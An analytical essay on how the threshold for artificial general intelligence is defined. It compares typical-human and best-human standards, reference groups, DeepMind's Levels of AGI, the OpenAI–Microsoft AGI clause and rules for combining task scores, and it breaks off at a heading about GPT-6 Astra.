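# Whether AGI must match the best human creative work or only the typical human's general competence

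## What AGI means and why its threshold is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are as general as a person's. Several companies are trying to build one, and forecasters predict when it will arrive, but people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Some would accept the broad competence of an ordinary adult, while others require work that only the most gifted people produce, such as a great novel or a new scientific theory.

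Two people can agree about what a system has done and where it has failed, yet disagree about whether it is AGI, because they differ over the threshold, meaning the level of ability at which a system counts as AGI. Suppose that a system can write a competent short story on any subject within a minute, answer letters, keep accounts, explain a lease and pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game, but has never written a novel that critics would call great. One reader of its stories concludes that it has general intelligence, because it does whatever most adults do with their minds about as well as they do. Another concludes that it does not, because human minds have produced great literature and the system cannot. Further testing might not resolve their disagreement, since they may already agree about the system's abilities.

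In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the people who argued over this paper largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its model Astra. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term, found that Astra sped up his work but lacked a creative spark, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

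Aguilera Briones traces the dispute to the word "intelligence", which both describes and praises, like the terms from art and politics that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested. If that is right, new evidence about AI systems may not settle the dispute. Some definitions can still be better than others, and Aguilera Briones recommends asking what purpose the concept should serve and which definition serves it.

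### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud considered what would happen to the balance between states once machines could run arms production without people. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in practically any part of industrial or military work. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their application does not require. A system that could do this industrial and military work would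 therefore meet his definition even if it could not write a poem.

The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title was "Real AI", which he thought too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He also considered "strong AI", but the philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase in connection with whether machines have minds. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed an unfair name for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Goertzel asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of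 Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The term "AGI" was introduced to contrast with systems like Deep Blue. Deep Blue played chess well enough to beat a champion, but AGI's advocates faulted it because it could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term because they thought their colleagues were training computers to master single tasks and forgetting about broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative for everybody else's research, but her account agrees with Mitchell's about the contrast.

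So the word was coined to mark breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, and it didn't specify depth, which is how well the system does each. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google drew the same distinction for Musser, saying that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. This history gives some support to the undemanding reader of our stories, because nothing in the original contrast requires masterpieces. The support is limited, partly because people who use a word later don't have to keep its original meaning. Goertzel's book also considered systems beyond the human level, and Gubrud expected that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it.

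### Four choices in a definition

Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people has to decide four things:

1. which tasks count;
2. which people the system has to be compared with (the reference group);
3. how well it must do beside them;
4. how to combine its results on many tasks into one verdict.

The phrase "human-level" does not by itself set a definite threshold for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues in mathematical terms that there is no canonical distribution of tasks, no agreed way to aggregate abilities, and no fixed resource budget against which to normalise performance. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as the basis of a theoretical definition. That seems right for theory, but a sociological comparison may be what a forecaster or regulator needs, and it becomes definite enough once someone specifies the tasks,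 the method of aggregation and the resource budget.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts carpentry but not a poem that nobody would pay for. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken instead of a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which includes the poem but not the carpentry. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as not truly general, the first because it omits work without economic value and the second because it omits physical work. Physical work used to be part of the idea. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. According to Mitchell, in Scientific American, common definitions dropped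 physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. This is a reason to treat any list of tasks with some care.

A list of tasks can also set a standard of quality without stating it. Much of the difference between "write a story" and "write a great novel" is how well someone has to write, even though they look like two different tasks.

Proposed thresholds for AGI vary widely depending on which people the AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses well-educated individuals for comparison and expressly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that such people know between them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reserves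 the term in its briefing *AGI* for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level.

Performing "as well as" humans and performing "better than" them are different requirements, and whether a system meets either one depends on the conditions. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Suppose our story-writing system produces a thousand drafts and an editor picks the one that equals a professional's work. The definition must specify beforehand whether this counts as the system's achievement.

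The charter's only guidance on combining results is the word "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that it is unclear what "most" means and which tasks qualify. Legg gave a far stricter rule in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said we have AGI for practical purposes when people who make some effort can no longer find a cognitive task on which the machine falls below human performance. A system that has never written a great novel can easily pass under "most". Under Legg's rule a single failure disqualifies it, but whether the missing novel is a failure depends on whose performance counts as human, so the fourth choice gives no answer until the second is made.

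The definitions below, some of them in use by companies and some by forecasters, show how differently people have chosen.

| Definition | Tasks | Reference group | How well | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans", with no group specified | Better | Most of the work |
| High-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*) | Human professions | A typical human | At least as well | Most professions |
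| Legg's rule (Dwarkesh Podcast) | Cognitive tasks | People, with no group specified | Not below | No exception that testers can find |
| METR | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Experts | At expert level | The vast majority |

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of AGI definition, to see how much the choice of definition matters. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those that rank systems by their capabilities, those built on psychological testing, or those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions because there was no evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources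 from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise works better as an illustration than as a finding about today's models.

### The typical-human and best-human standards

Two standards for how capable AGI must be matter most for creative work. The typical-human standard requires only the broad competence of an ordinary adult. The best-human standard requires AGI to equal what the most capable people achieve, including in creative work. The reader who granted general intelligence to the story-writing system holds the typical-human standard, and the one who refused holds the best-human standard.

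Legg now uses both thresholds to define two stages of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and "full AGI" if it covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. OpenAI has been less consistent. A system could satisfy its charter without composing anything notable, but when OpenAI (2019) announced an investment by Microsoft, it described AGI as a system that masters fields of study "to the world-expert level", and more of them than any one human, like a tool that "combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

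In this dispute, creative work means novels, films and poems, and some authors also include scientific theories. Legg groups theories with symphonies, and OpenAI has grouped Curie with Bach. The grouping is understandable, since all of these works are rare and admired for similar reasons, but we judge them in different ways. Experiments can support a theory, while a novel's standing depends on readers and critics, who may take decades to decide. A system might therefore reach the best-human standard in science well before anyone could agree that it had done so in fiction, or the reverse.

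The best-human standard is also close to superintelligence, which is an AI system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of people, while others use the word for a system that equals the best individuals. A system that matched the leading figure in every field would already surpass every person who ever lived, because nobody has led every field. Supporters of the best-human standard can avoid this consequence by requiring less, such as greatness in one art and ordinary competence elsewhere. Part of the disagreement may be about which label to use. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence.

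### The clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For almost seven years, money and legal rights depended on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market. Fortune (2019) reported that the partnership covered any technology short of AGI. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, so OpenAI could have released itself from obligations by deciding what a disputed term meant.

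The charter's definition was too loose for such a purpose, and the two companies seem to have looked for a firmer one. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this from a TechCrunch summary, so the account is second- or third-hand, and OpenAI did not give the figure in its announcements of 2019, October 2025 or April 2026. If the report is accurate, the contractual test had replaced the comparison with people with a measure of profit, so a system that only traded shares could have passed, and excellent creative work would have counted only for the money it could earn.

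The terms changed again on 28 October 2025. From then on, OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things still hung on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service for OpenAI's programming interface, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI's revenue-share payments continued until the panel verified AGI, a term that Microsoft (2025) published in the same words.
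- Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods ran until the panel's verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on whether AGI had been declared, since they ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI. The announcement did not include the charter's definition of AGI or any other, so the public never learned what the panel was supposed to look for. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison also quotes, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

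Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI test with fixed dates. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. The inference is strong, because the exclusivity that was to last until AGI has ended, and the payments that were to last until the panel's verdict now have a fixed term. The status of Microsoft's right to research methods is unclear, because OpenAI did not mention it in April.

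Legislators cannot always drop the term, because some official AI strategies and policies already refer to AGI. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that varying definitions could change how governments apply these policies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions.

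## Which human "human-level" refers to

Writers who call a system "human-level" may be comparing it with any of at least five reference groups:

- the median adult, who does a task better than half of all adults and worse than the other half;
- the well-educated adult, whom *A Definition of AGI* uses to set the top mark of its AGI Score;
- the median person who practises the skill in question, such as an average accountant for bookkeeping or an average novelist for novels;
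- the best person at each task, who is usually somebody else when the task changes;
- humanity as a whole, including what people achieve by working together.

The median adult and the median practitioner are about equally skilled at an activity that almost everyone practises, such as conversation, but their skill at writing novels differs greatly because few adults have written one. Education probably matters less for fiction than for most intellectual work. Schools teach algebra and essay writing, but very few people leave school able to write a novel, so the well-educated adult sets almost the same standard for fiction as the median adult.

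Some writers use several of these groups and label each one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI and superintelligence, distinguishes three kinds of AGI. "Weak" AGI works at the average human level, "partial" AGI does most tasks at expert level, and "full" AGI does all the intellectual work that even the most capable people do, without help. Two readers of the essay could therefore both say "AGI" when one means a system comparable to an ordinary adult and the other means one comparable to a team of leading specialists.

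Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with the median human and superintelligence with humanity as a whole. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. A threshold based on human performance rises as tools and schooling improve, and experts with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. For novels, the collective comparison probably adds little, since ten thousand writers working together might well produce nothing better than the best of them would alone. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by counting the group's best possible result, even if one member produces it.

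### "Skilled adults" in the Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sets out a widely used scale. It rates how well a system performs a task compared with people and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it can perform at that level.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable (a calculator, for example) |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
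| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso ("Exceptional" in the 2025 revision) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's. They match the labour replacement described in OpenAI's charter to level 4.

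Levels 2 to 4 depend on who counts as a skilled adult. Morris and colleagues define skilled adults as those "who possess the relevant skill". Their example is English writing, for which they would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. If the skill is writing novels, the natural reading is that skilled adults are people who write novels. A system is then Competent only if it equals the median novelist, who is far better at writing novels than the median adult. Very few people would meet that standard, although the word "competent" suggests an ordinary one.

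The example of English writing also allows a much lower threshold. Someone could classify a novel as English writing and compare the system with all fluent, literate adults, most of whom have never tried to write a novel. This seems a worse reading, because writing a novel takes more than fluency in English. But the paper has no rule about how finely to divide skills, so whoever names the task also chooses the reference group.

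Because the reference group changes between levels 1 and 2, level 1 (Emerging) also covers a wide range of ability. It includes both a system that barely matches an unskilled person and one that writes novels better than nearly everyone who isn't a novelist, but worse than the median novelist.

Even Morris and colleagues do not always keep to their definition. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Under their definition, an Expert system would have to match the top tenth of people skilled at drawing. Other writers have left out the word "skilled". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) presents the levels as the share of people whom a system outperforms. Genewein and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the original paper, equate Competent AGI with the median human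 on most cognitive tasks. The omission hardly matters for conversation, but for novels it lowers the threshold from the median novelist to a person who has never written a novel.

### DeepMind's 2026 baseline

Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compares systems with a cross-section of adults who have finished upper secondary school, whether or not they practise the skill under test. It proposes a wide sample to cover the full range of human ability, but restricts it to educated adults because real-world work draws on knowledge people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

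The tasks cover ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but according to the framework, that alone isn't enough to draw conclusions from, since no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of what people can do.

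The tasks do not include writing a novel. The framework treats creativity as hard to isolate and measure, because the quality of a new work is subjective and depends on the field. It would test some of the abilities behind creative work, such as producing varied ideas. A system could therefore outscore everyone in the sample on every faculty without anyone having judged a story it wrote.

### An invented example

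Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1,000 have finished a novel, 100 have published one and 1 has won a major prize. Suppose also that ranking all the adults by how well they write novels puts the prize-winner first, then the other published novelists, then those with only an unpublished novel, then everyone else. The country's 300,000 well-educated adults hold the top 300,000 places in this ranking.

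| Standard | Rank that the system must equal | Who holds that rank |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 500,000 | Someone who has never finished a novel |
| Median well-educated adult | 150,000 | Someone who has never finished a novel |
| 99th percentile of all adults | 10,000 | Someone who has never finished a novel |
| Competent (people who have finished a novel) | 500 | An unpublished novelist |
| Expert (same group) | 100 | The lowest-ranked published novelist |
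| Virtuoso (same group) | 10 | One of the leading published novelists |
| Best person | 1 | The prize-winner |
| Humanity as a whole | 1 or above | The prize-winner, or a group that could do better |
| Superhuman | Above 1 | Nobody |

The median novelist in this country writes novels better than 99.95% of adults. A system that wrote them better than 99% of adults would still rank 9,500 places below the median novelist, and so would not reach the Competent level.

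The thresholds move again if we change who counts as skilled. If the reference group is 100 published novelists, a system must rank 50th to be Competent, 10th to be Expert and 1st to be Virtuoso, so Virtuoso is the same as the best-human standard. If the group is every fluent and literate adult, and there are 900,000 of them, the ranks become 450,000, 90,000 and 9,000, and a system could be a Virtuoso without being able to finish a novel.

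We would learn little about the top of this ranking from a random sample of the public. A sample of 1,000 adults from the country would include, on average, one person who had finished a novel, and only about one such sample in a thousand would include the prize-winner. To compare a system with good novelists, testers would have to recruit them specifically.

The ranking is artificial. Some people who have never attempted a novel would write a better one than some who have finished theirs, and publishers and prize juries make mistakes. Better data would not solve another problem, which is that the median adult, at rank 500,000, has written no novel to compare with the system's. If testers score the missing novel as zero, a system passes with any finished book, however bad. If they ask what this person would write after some preparation, they have to decide how much preparation to allow.

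### Why no one can do "anything any human can do"

People sometimes define AGI as a system that can do anything any human can do. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that this definition seems to require only normal ability but actually requires genius, since "any human" includes Einstein. It adds in passing that perhaps nobody would qualify, because no one is world-class at everything.

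The definition sets the threshold for each task at the level of the person who does it best. Different people are best at different tasks, so the system has to match the best performer on every task, which no single person can do.

Even a modest version of this composite, such as a person in the top 1% at each of five abilities, would be rare. If the abilities were independent, meaning that skill at one did not predict skill at another, the proportion of such people would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, which is fewer than one person on Earth.

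Human abilities aren't independent, however. The faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* overlap and build on one another, so a person who reasons well has an advantage at many tasks. This correlation makes it much less rare to excel at all five abilities. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.3, about one person in 240,000 is in the top 1% at all five. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about one in 13,000, or roughly 600,000 people worldwide. With perfect correlation, it would be one in 100, because the same people would lead in everything.

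Even when abilities are correlated, a person who passes the threshold in one field is less likely to pass it in another as the threshold rises. The top 1% of adults is a large group, and a bright, well-schooled person can belong to it in several subjects, but is much less likely to be the best person alive in five. Under the bell-curve model, unless the correlation is perfect, the chance that one person leads in two fields approaches zero as the population grows. The model also leaves out the time that mastery takes, and a person who spends thirty years on fiction has less time left for physics. The objection about correlation therefore doesn't refute the claim that "anything any human can do" describes nobody, although it does refute the figure of one in ten billion.

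A composite of medians has a milder form of the same problem. If the ten faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be one in eleven. A system that passes the median on every faculty therefore has more even abilities than most people. Morris and colleagues think a general system should have to pass a very high percentage of tasks but probably not all, partly because we regard people as generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven.

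### Having a skill and being able to learn it

A system can also be compared with people by how well it learns, rather than by what it can already do. Morris and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, and their own tests of generality would include learning new skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes learning among its ten faculties. It notes that many current systems learn only during training or from their current input, but should be able to continue acquiring knowledge and retain it.

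Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AGI modelled on the brain, thinks the mark of AGI is that it can work out for itself how to do a task it could not do before. In *what do i mean by artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts teaching an AI system to drive, which takes companies dozens of experts and years of work, with an ordinary person learning to drive, which takes a few hours of practice and no redesign of the brain. He imagines a single AGI design whose copies could learn every job in the economy.

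His *Response to Blake Richards* applies this to an objection from Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, who had argued that no system would be good at everything from predicting how proteins fold to managing traffic. Byrnes replies that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need to have these skills in advance. If asked to predict how a protein folds, it would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, or read the textbooks and invent something like it. He gives the example of a young John von Neumann, the mathematician, with the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and thirty years for each problem. Von Neumann might build a protein-folding system, and in another thirty years a robot traffic guard. Much of the work of figuring out what to build and then building it would be the same for both, even though they call for unrelated expertise.

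This answers Richards's worry about specialization, but it doesn't settle which humans AGI should be compared with. An ordinary person who learns to drive and a von Neumann who reinvents AlphaFold are both figuring something out, but at very different levels. In the discussion under *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, the essayist accepts that AGI is about solving new problems but objects that Byrnes requires this ability at the level of a genius. The objection seems fair. Byrnes also expects AGI to do what took whole societies, such as inventing language and science from scratch, so his account moves from what an ordinary learner can do to what humanity as a whole has done.

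Byrnes would even let the system delegate. If a von Neumann-like AGI could never learn to write good advertising copy, it could train another AGI to be like the advertising executive David Ogilvy and ask it for help. Richards had wondered whether a society of specialists should count as one AGI, and Byrnes answers that it should. By the same reasoning, a system that could not write a great novel would still meet the best-human standard if it could create another system that could.

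A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* proposed that AGI should do every computer task as well as the median human who has had one month of training. The commenter included the training because most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so a system could equal the median human without being able to play, yet we would expect AGI to play at about the level of a casual player. The proposal can also be applied to novels. The median adult hasn't written one, but we can ask what that adult would write after a month of instruction.

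A month is long enough to learn basic chess, but far too short to learn surgery or write most novels. The essayist suggested "appropriate training" instead, and would give the system the same training as the person wherever a job depends on special knowledge, such as an organisation's classified procedures. This standard is fairer to both the person and the system but less definite, because somebody has to decide how long a novelist's training should last, and each added year raises the threshold.

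How much training a system has had also matters. In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a person or machine acquires new skills, a definition explained in an AI Engineer talk. If a language model has taken in more novels than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a person who has read a few hundred writes equally mediocre ones, the two would be rated the same on their finished work, but the model would compare badly under Chollet's definition.

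### Whether an ordinary adult could learn to write a fine novel

Existing novelists are poor evidence on this question. They chose to write, and many kept going because the results encouraged them. In the invented country, 999,000 adults have never finished a novel, but that count does not distinguish people who could not write one from people who never wanted to. Finding out would require paying randomly chosen adults to study and write for perhaps ten years.

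There is reason to be hopeful about the result, because ordinary adults speak at least one language fluently, tell stories about people they know and understand a good deal about motives, all of which a novelist needs. But a fine novel also takes an ear for sentences and a sense of what to leave out, and people may differ in these as much as they differ in musical ability. Plenty of people write for years without producing a fine book. There is very little evidence to go on, but it seems likely that most of the trainees would finish something readable, a minority would write a fine novel and hardly any would write a great one.

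A few successes would not raise a standard based on the median trainee. But if the median trainee did write a fine novel, the typical-human standard, understood as a standard for learning, would require one from an AI system too, and the story-writing system described earlier would fall short until it could produce one. The best-human standard would also look less exclusive, because ordinary people who had the time could meet part of it.

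If the median trainee could not write a fine novel, the typical-human standard would not require a system to write one, however much training it had. Supporters of the best-human standard would then need a reason other than generality to demand such a rare talent, since most people lack it and are still generally intelligent. They probably need such a reason for a great novel anyway, because few people expect that training alone would enable the median adult to write one.

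## How results across many tasks become one verdict

A reference group sets a pass mark for each task, but AI systems usually pass some tasks and fail others, so a definition of AGI also needs a rule for combining the results. The rule matters less when we judge people, because their abilities are correlated. When all of a person's scores are close together, almost any rule gives the same verdict. Current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, an uneven profile often called "jagged". The verdict depends more on the rule as the profile becomes more uneven.

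### Four rules and an invented system

Someone who has to reach a single verdict could use any of these rules:

- the system must pass every task;
- it must pass most tasks;
- its average score must reach the pass mark;
- its weakest ability decides.

The first and last rules always agree if the pass mark is the same for every task, because the lowest score reaches the mark only when all the others do. The last rule also gives a number that shows how far the system is from passing.

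Suppose testers score a system from 0 to 100 on ten abilities. It scores 95 on nine and 20 on the tenth, long creative work such as novels and film scripts. The ordinary mean is (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is about 81.3. It is lower because a poor score lowers a product more than a sum, and a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

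| Rule | Result | Pass mark 80 | Pass mark 85 | Pass mark 90 | Creative score needed at pass mark 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 9 of 10 pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| Mean | 87.5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 45 |
| Geometric mean | 81.3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | About 55 |
| Weakest ability, or every task | 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90 |

Creative work therefore decides the verdict only under some rules for combining results. If a system only has to pass most tasks, it needs no creative ability. If it is judged by its weakest ability, it has to meet the standard for novels as well as for everything else. Two people could agree on how good a novel AGI should write, and that the system's novels are poor, yet reach opposite verdicts because one averages the results across tasks and the other goes by the weakest.

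Averaging makes sense where strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when a forgetful lawyer takes good notes. It makes less sense where a job needs several abilities at once. Requiring a system to pass every task has a practical drawback, because an accidental failure becomes more likely as the list grows. A system with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tasks would pass them all about 37% of the time.

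How testers divide up the tasks also matters. If they split long creative work into ten separate tasks (novels, films, plays, symphonies and so on) and the system scores 20 on each, it passes only 9 of 19 tasks, so it fails even the "most tasks" rule, and its mean falls to about 55.5. Testers could instead make creative work a tenth of a broad "writing" ability and give the system 95 for the rest. Its writing score would then be 87.5. That would be its lowest score, so with a pass mark of 85 the system would pass under every rule despite its poor novels.

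Blaise Agüera y Arcas in effect treats one ability, language, as sufficient for AGI. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended set of other tasks and can call on other programs where it is weak. By this rule, AGI arrived with the first large language models. Musser points out that language does not play this role in people, since some who lose their speech through brain damage can still play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ from us in this respect, and he may be right, but a system with the breadth to attempt a novel may still not write a good one.

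### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* compares systems with a well-educated adult, using tasks and weights fixed in advance. It takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Researchers developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well, since each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with broad ones such as reasoning and memory above narrow ones such as spatial scanning.

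Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total, called the AGI Score. The paper's results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), were as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
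| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total of 57% is an average of its domain scores. It scored zero in its weakest domain, so its geometric mean is also zero. It earned full marks in two domains and at least half marks in five, just short of a majority. *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing every domain score beside the total because the total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one session to the next.

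The warning applies to the score as a measure of progress. The paper's rule for the verdict is much stricter. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and that requires full marks in every domain, so the forgetful system with 90% would fail. The paper does allow some gaps within domains. For example, a system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology.

The paper uses equal weights but acknowledges that others would be reasonable. On-the-spot reasoning might deserve more weight because, in people, it predicts performance on many other tests. The paper doesn't give it more because the same correlation may not hold for machines. Under equal weights, using a mouse quickly is worth 1%, the same as writing an essay. The standard is also higher than what a typical educated adult would reach. Full marks on pattern puzzles require scoring in the top tenth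 of the population, and the paper describes a score of 100% as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension.

Creative production does enter the score, in small pieces:

- Writing is worth 3%. A system earns all of it with at least 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. GPT-4 already had full marks.
- Making images and short videos is worth 3%. The examples include a horse with eight legs and a grizzly bear catching a fish. GPT-5 scored 2%.
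- Producing ideas quickly is worth at most 4%. The tasks include listing uses for a pencil in one minute and describing a sunset in three different moods. Psychologists call this divergent thinking, meaning the production of many varied ideas from one prompt, and treat it as a partial measure of creativity. To pass, a system has to equal a typical well-educated adult.

On this generous count, creative production makes up a tenth of the score, and none of it requires writing anything longer than an essay. The music tests cover rhythm and the comparison of notes but not composition. Stories and films are mainly there to be understood and remembered. In one test, the system watches a film and answers questions about its characters two days later, and in one of the sample questions it has to summarise the ending of a user's novel draft.

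A system could therefore score 100% without being able to write a novel. This is consistent with the paper's aim of measuring what well-educated people can commonly do. It also means that no AGI Score can settle an argument with someone who holds the best-human standard.

### When a definition leaves out the rule

Many definitions of AGI are much less specific. Aguilera Briones criticises those that require only human-level performance on cognitive tasks because they fix "neither battery, aggregation rule nor success condition". A battery is the set of tests, and an aggregation rule is what this section has called a combining rule. Until someone supplies these details, nobody can tell whether a system meets the definition, and the person who supplies them is often the one claiming that it does. That person can choose tasks on which the system does well, or add and remove tasks after seeing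 the results.

The verdict can depend heavily on how results are combined. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. *A Definition of AGI* uses the same reference group but requires the full set of tasks, and it did not find AGI in the systems it examined. The phrase "well-educated adult" alone does not reveal this difference.

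Aguilera Briones considers the defense that if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, also requiring human-like long-term memory might set the threshold too high. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument, but one for choosing one definition over another, and says people should make it openly and declare their interests.

Even *A Definition of AGI* leaves some discretion, according to Aguilera Briones, because its developers chose the weights and adapted the human tests to machines. A test that psychologists have validated on people may also measure something different in a machine. These are real weaknesses, but easier to deal with than an unstated rule. A critic who dislikes the published weights can change them and recalculate the total.

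### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

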